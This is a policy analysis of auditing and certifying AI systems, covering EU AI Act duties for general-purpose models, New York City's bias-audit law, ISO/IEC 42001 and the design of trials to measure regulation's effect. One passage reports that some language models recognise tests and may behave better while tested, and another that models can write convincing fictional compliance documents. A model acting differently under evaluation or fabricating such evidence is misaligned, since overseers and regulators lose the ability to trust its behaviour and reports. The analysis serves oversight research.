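Developers of models that pose a systemic risk have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

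Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025, to show that they meet these duties. But only a harmonised standard could give them a presumption of conformity, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models.

The Code's safety chapter relies heavily on written frameworks and reports. One commitment, analysed in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), requires a company to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. The company must describe this arrangement in its safety framework and give the people involved enough staff, money, information and computing power. The analysis includes a detailed checklist. A regulator could easily use such a checklist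 to confirm that the company has named a risk owner, but would find it much harder to tell whether that person could delay a release.

The Code also calls for independent outside evaluations of models with systemic risk. Developers may skip them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can:

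- demand documents and information;
- evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough or it needs to investigate a systemic risk;
- require the developer to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
- fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Because the Commission can evaluate models itself, it can check a developer's documentation instead of taking it on trust. But it isn't required to test a model before release, so a developer can launch one that no official has examined. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

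### Audits and published documents in the United States

California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model, but it doesn't require an outside audit. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor.

Laws that rely on outside assessors must also specify who may do the work. An EU notified body must show that it is independent and competent before it can assess anyone. Letting anyone evaluate AI models without a licence would make it easier for lenient or unqualified firms to offer evaluations, but the slow start in Europe shows that approving assessors can take years.

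A government's power to act on a bad evaluation result could matter more than the licence. Suppose the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If an evaluator found a serious danger that wasn't both imminent and catastrophic, the government couldn't block the model.

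## What the evidence implies for assessing AI systems

The EU's rules for high-risk AI don't start until December 2027, so nobody can yet compare harm before and after conformity assessment. For now, predictions have to rely on evidence from older regimes that require similar proof, and from New York City, where employers have needed bias audits for some hiring software since July 2023.

### What each part of the procedure resembles

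| Part of the AI regime | Closest older regime | What the older evidence predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation and database entries | GDPR records | Writing them reveals some problems; no measured effect on harm |
| Internal control by the provider | Hospitals' attestations, defence contractors' scores | Some gains at weak firms, and inflated claims where nobody checks |
| Quality management systems and ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO 27001 | Certificates help firms sell; effect on harm unknown |
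| Assessment by a notified body | Common Criteria | Testing catches false claims but misses faults outside the scope |
| Reports of serious incidents | Breach-disclosure laws | A modest fall in harm |
| The Commission's own evaluations of general-purpose models | Unannounced repeat measurements at Indian factories | More honest reports, and less harm if penalties follow |

Internal control matters most, because it covers tools for hiring, credit and education. The comparison with defence contractors may make it look more reliable than it is, because AI providers have a stronger reason to pass themselves. A contractor could honestly report a low score and still bid for work, but a provider that fails its own assessment can't legally sell the product.

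In the hospital studies, compliance improved security only at hospitals with immature security operations. This suggests that certifying AI systems would mainly benefit companies that do little testing of their own. A small software company that has never compared its tool's error rates for men and women may find a serious problem the first time it does so, while a large company with its own testing team would mostly be writing down what it already does.

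### Where AI harm differs from a data breach

Some harm from AI systems comes from ordinary security failures, such as when an attacker tricks a chatbot into revealing customers' data. The evidence from security regimes applies fairly directly to these failures, but applying it to other kinds of harm requires more care.

Sampling finds discrimination and wrong decisions more easily than it finds the security gaps that lead to break-ins. An intruder can use a single account that nobody closed, and an auditor who checks 25 accounts will often miss it. A biased hiring tool makes the same kind of mistake across thousands of applicants, so a sample can reveal it. The CV-scoring tool in the invented test missed 20% of 400 qualified men and 35% of 400 qualified women. That 15-point gap is almost five times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. A written test report can therefore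 be more useful for AI than for security, provided that it includes the right measure and the test applicants resemble the real ones.

Rejected applicants rarely suspect the software, so a false declaration of fairness can go undetected for years. A provider's unsupported claim of fairness is therefore less useful than a similar claim about security. Records of individual decisions become more useful, because they may be the only place where the harm is visible. If a provider keeps every score together with the applicant's sex, someone else can later calculate the gap between men's and women's scores.

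Documents become less useful when a product changes after assessment, as happens with Common Criteria certificates. But an AI tool's results can also change when its software stays the same, for instance if an employer that used it to fill office jobs starts using it for warehouse jobs.

During tests, some language models generate text stating that they are probably being tested, and such a model may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Similarly, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only while the tests lasted. Researchers discovered the gap by measuring exhaust on the road. Test detection makes test reports less useful and weakens the case for replacing paperwork with laboratory tests, but it strengthens the case for measuring systems in real use. The problem mainly concerns tools built on large language models, because a simple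 scoring formula can't detect a test.

### What New York City's bias audits have shown

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to choose candidates must have an independent auditor check the tool every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, which is the rate at which the tool selects that group divided by the highest rate for any group. Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

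The ratio covers all applicants, not just qualified ones, so the invented CV-scoring tool would look fine at 0.91 (32% ÷ 35%).

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi and colleagues argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this can't reliably detect bias, because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants and 16 are men, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's.

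For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers, where they found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do, so two employers could use the same software and reach opposite conclusions.

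Wright and colleagues also point out that employers have a financial reason to stay silent. They calculate that the city's fine is at most $547,500 a year, while a published audit with bad results could help applicants win a much larger discrimination case. Employers with good results are therefore probably more likely to publish them, which may have made the published record look too good. Privacy seals, by contrast, attracted less trustworthy websites.

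For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the earlier study, in which 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8, because each audit can contain many ratios. If an audit contains 18 ratios, and each independently has a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, the chance that at least one does is 52%. Some of the low ratios may reflect chance in small groups rather than bias.

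A bigger problem is missing data. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

| | Known men | Known women | Sex unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Selected | 50 | 45 | Unknown |

The published impact ratio for women would be 0.9 (45% ÷ 50%). If all 40 unknown applicants were women and the tool rejected them all, it would have selected 45 of 140 women, and the ratio would be 0.64. If it selected them all instead, the ratio would be 1.21. Gerchick and colleagues calculated these limits for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. That figure is a worst case, because the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

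The quality of the other data varied too. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but 16% used test data, which in some cases consisted of randomly generated scores. Audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seem to include results from the same analyses. This may be legitimate, because the law lets employers that use the same tool pool their data. But someone applying to JetBlue can't tell how many of the applicants in its audit applied to JetBlue.

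Auditors also calculated the ratios differently. Under the law's formula, no ratio can exceed 1 because the denominator is the highest selection rate. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Two honest auditors could therefore publish different ratios for the same tool.

### How the city checked the audits

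In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department found one problem in the audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. All 32 companies had published audits, so the review could not have found an employer that had ignored the law entirely.

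Complaints didn't fill the gap. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Getting every call through would have helped only a little, since most rejected applicants have no reason to suspect the software.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells the audits the law requires. The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted one. It refused to research why so few people complain. Enforcement may soon get tougher because the department has a new commissioner, more money and more staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies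 to list their automated hiring tools now.

Researchers don't know whether the law has reduced discrimination, and *Null Compliance* concludes that they can't find out while employers have so much discretion. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers have stopped using the tools. Nobody audits the recruiters who read the CVs instead, so this change could make hiring fairer or less fair.

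The EU has avoided some of these problems. A provider can't exempt a CV-scoring tool that profiles people, and the EU database will list the tools on sale. But New York is stricter in requiring an outside auditor and published results for each group, while the EU lets providers of hiring tools assess themselves.

### No outcome data for ISO/IEC 42001

No published study appears to compare harm at organisations with and without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Accredited certification began only in 2024–2025, and *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications of language models, calls the evidence on adoption thin. *CORTEX* (2025) cites research suggesting that the standard can improve how organisations govern AI, but better governance does not by itself show that harm has fallen.

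The certificate alone is unlikely to have a large effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that, like an ISO 27001 certificate, it covers a process and not any particular system. Some of that process may not be new. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how the logistics company TVS SCS UK began by matching the standard's requirements to management systems it already had, including one for ISO 27001. This saves money, but a company that reuses its existing procedures may change little about its AI.

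### The dispute over documentation

Supporters of documentation argue that it makes clear who is responsible. Many hiring tools combine a general-purpose model from one company, extra training by another and an employer's own settings. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) explains that under the AI Act, a company that builds on another developer's model mostly relies on that developer's documentation and must document the parts it controls, such as its own training data. If a hiring tool discriminates, an investigator can see who was supposed to test what.

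Documents also give regulators and courts something to check. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), by the lawyers Jennie Cunningham and Amanda Witt, describes a Connecticut law, effective October 2027, that requires employers to notify people about automated hiring tools but does not require bias audits. Courts may still consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, so an employer that tested its tool has a reason to keep the results. Likewise, the New York Comptroller could find 17 potential violations only because employers had published something to examine.

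The case against documentation-based certification is its cost and the false assurance it can give. Gerchick and colleagues describe a vendor that claimed its audit ensured its screening features were free of any bias, although the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit used only test data and marked every result in green. An employer that trusts either audit may stop looking for discrimination.

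Language models make convincing paperwork much easier to produce. To test how well other models assess compliance, *AIReg-Bench* (2025) instructs a language model to write sections of technical documentation for AI systems, with consistent, realistic detail and without revealing that the evidence is fictional. A dishonest provider could give a model much the same instructions, so assessors should no longer treat detailed, consistent documents as a sign that somebody did the work they describe.

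The cost is easier to justify for some documents than for others. A dated test report that includes the raw data lets an outsider repeat the calculation, and a document that names someone who can withdraw the tool gives investigators a person to question. A general fairness policy does neither. Software can also lower the cost of checking. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their audit firm built to help employers comply with New York's law. They also report unreliable data and incomplete coverage of demographic groups, which software can't fix.

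### How to design an assessment that finds harm

**Assessors should test the system in use.** Payment-card scanners certified a shop full of planted flaws, and some New York audits used invented data, so a test helps only if it resembles real use. An assessor could send pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name through employers' normal application systems and compare the scores. Gerchick and colleagues suggest audits of this kind. A model would be less likely to recognise the test because the CVs would arrive like any others. Recruiters would waste time on fictional applicants, however, so assessors would need legal permission and would have to withdraw the applications quickly.

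**The law should set the scope of assessments.** SK Telecom's certificate left out the network that attackers entered, and New York City employers could decide that the city's hiring law didn't apply to them. Government bodies may leave things out too. A state audit found that the city relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they used, according to City & State (2026). A simple rule would cover any software that scores, ranks or rejects job applicants, however much weight the employer gives the result. It would also cover harmless tools, such as a filter for a legally required licence, and their providers would pay for assessments that prevent little harm.

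**Providers should not choose their assessors.** In Gujarat, randomly assigning pollution auditors, paying them centrally and repeating their measurements cut false reports by about 80%. This approach may be harder to apply to AI auditors. In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with New York's law and found wide disagreement about what counts as a legitimate auditor. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and vendors. A regulator would therefore need to approve assessors and guarantee their access to data before it could assign them, which would take time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most advanced models, also considers alternatives to letting the audited company pay.

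**Changes should trigger new tests.** Common Criteria customers sometimes have to choose between a certified product and a patched one. Requiring a full assessment for every change to an AI tool would create the same problem, and providers might delay improvements. A less burdensome rule would require providers to run a standard set of tests on each release, and to get a full assessment only if the results worsened by more than a specified amount or the tool got a new purpose. Providers would learn to pass repeated tests, so the assessor should keep some of the cases secret and replace them regularly.

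**Bad results should have consequences.** New York's law requires no specific action after a bad bias audit, as a city spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *NYC law promises to regulate AI in hiring, but leaves crucial gaps* (2023). By October 2026, South Korea had not revoked any certificate because of a breach. If officials are reluctant to punish a certified company, a rule could automatically suspend a tool's approval when its error rates differ too much between groups, until the provider fixes the tool. But a fixed limit encourages manipulation, as shown by the many readings just below the legal limit in Gujarat. A suspension would also leave employers without the tool in the middle of hiring, so they would need a short transition period.

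**Providers should report incidents, and regulators should look for them too.** American disclosure laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%, a better record than most forms of documentation have. The effect might be smaller for AI, because providers can't report discrimination they haven't noticed, and a duty to report gives them a reason not to look. The law could weaken that incentive by punishing a failure to monitor more severely than a reported incident, but this is hard to enforce because the regulator would have to judge how much monitoring was enough.

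A regulator that can afford only one of these measures should probably retest a random sample of assessed systems. Repeat measurements were part of the only package here tested in a randomised trial, and they discourage false statements in every other document by making them more likely to be caught. However, the trial can't show how much retesting would achieve without the rest of the package.

### How a regulator could measure the effect

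The EU's rules take effect on the same day for all the high-risk uses on the Annex III list, so a fall in harm afterwards could have many causes. Comparing new tools with exempt older ones wouldn't solve this, because their designs will differ.

The Commission has the power to extend third-party assessment to hiring tools later, and it could learn more by staggering that extension. It could divide the providers into two groups by lottery, start the requirement a year earlier for one group, and compare the two groups' incidents during that year. The early group would complain, with some reason, that its competitors had avoided the cost. But the advantage would last only a year, and every provider would have the same chance of getting it.

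Assigning assessors at random would be easier. For many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the Commission already has to delegate third-party assessment to a notified body. The Commission could choose that body by lottery and have a second body repeat some of the tests.

Suppose that 10% of providers have a serious incident each year, and that the regulator wants to be able to detect a fall to 7%. The usual formula for the number of providers in each group is:

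n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.10 and p₂ is 0.07. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size.

n = 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.0651) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 1,350

With 1,350 providers per group, the regulator would expect about 135 incidents in one group and 95 in the other. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a fall from 10% to 9%, would take about 13,500 providers per group.

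Assigning whole countries to early or late groups would be politically simpler but wouldn't work, because providers in the same country share regulators and customers and so tend to resemble one another. With 50 providers per country and a correlation of only 0.02 between them, the study would need about twice as many providers as it would if it assigned them individually. That means 54 countries in each group, and the EU has only 27 in total.

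Detection bias could also hide the effect. If outside assessment raised the share of incidents that providers notice from 50% to 71%, a real fall in the incident rate from 10% to 7% would not show up in the data.

The regulator can avoid this by measuring harm directly, for example by sending the same paired CVs through every provider's tool. Every provider then contributes a measurement, not just the one in ten that has an incident. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in the gap between paired CVs would need about 390 providers per group (2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.2²). The trial in Gujarat found an effect of about that size with 473 factories in total, partly because it measured each one several times. These tests would cover discrimination by hiring tools but not other harms, such as leaks of applicants' data.

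None of these designs would work for the most advanced general-purpose models, because only a few companies build them. For those models, the Commission would learn more by testing each one itself and by investigating every serious incident to find out whether the developer's documents had described the safeguard that failed and whether anyone had tested it.
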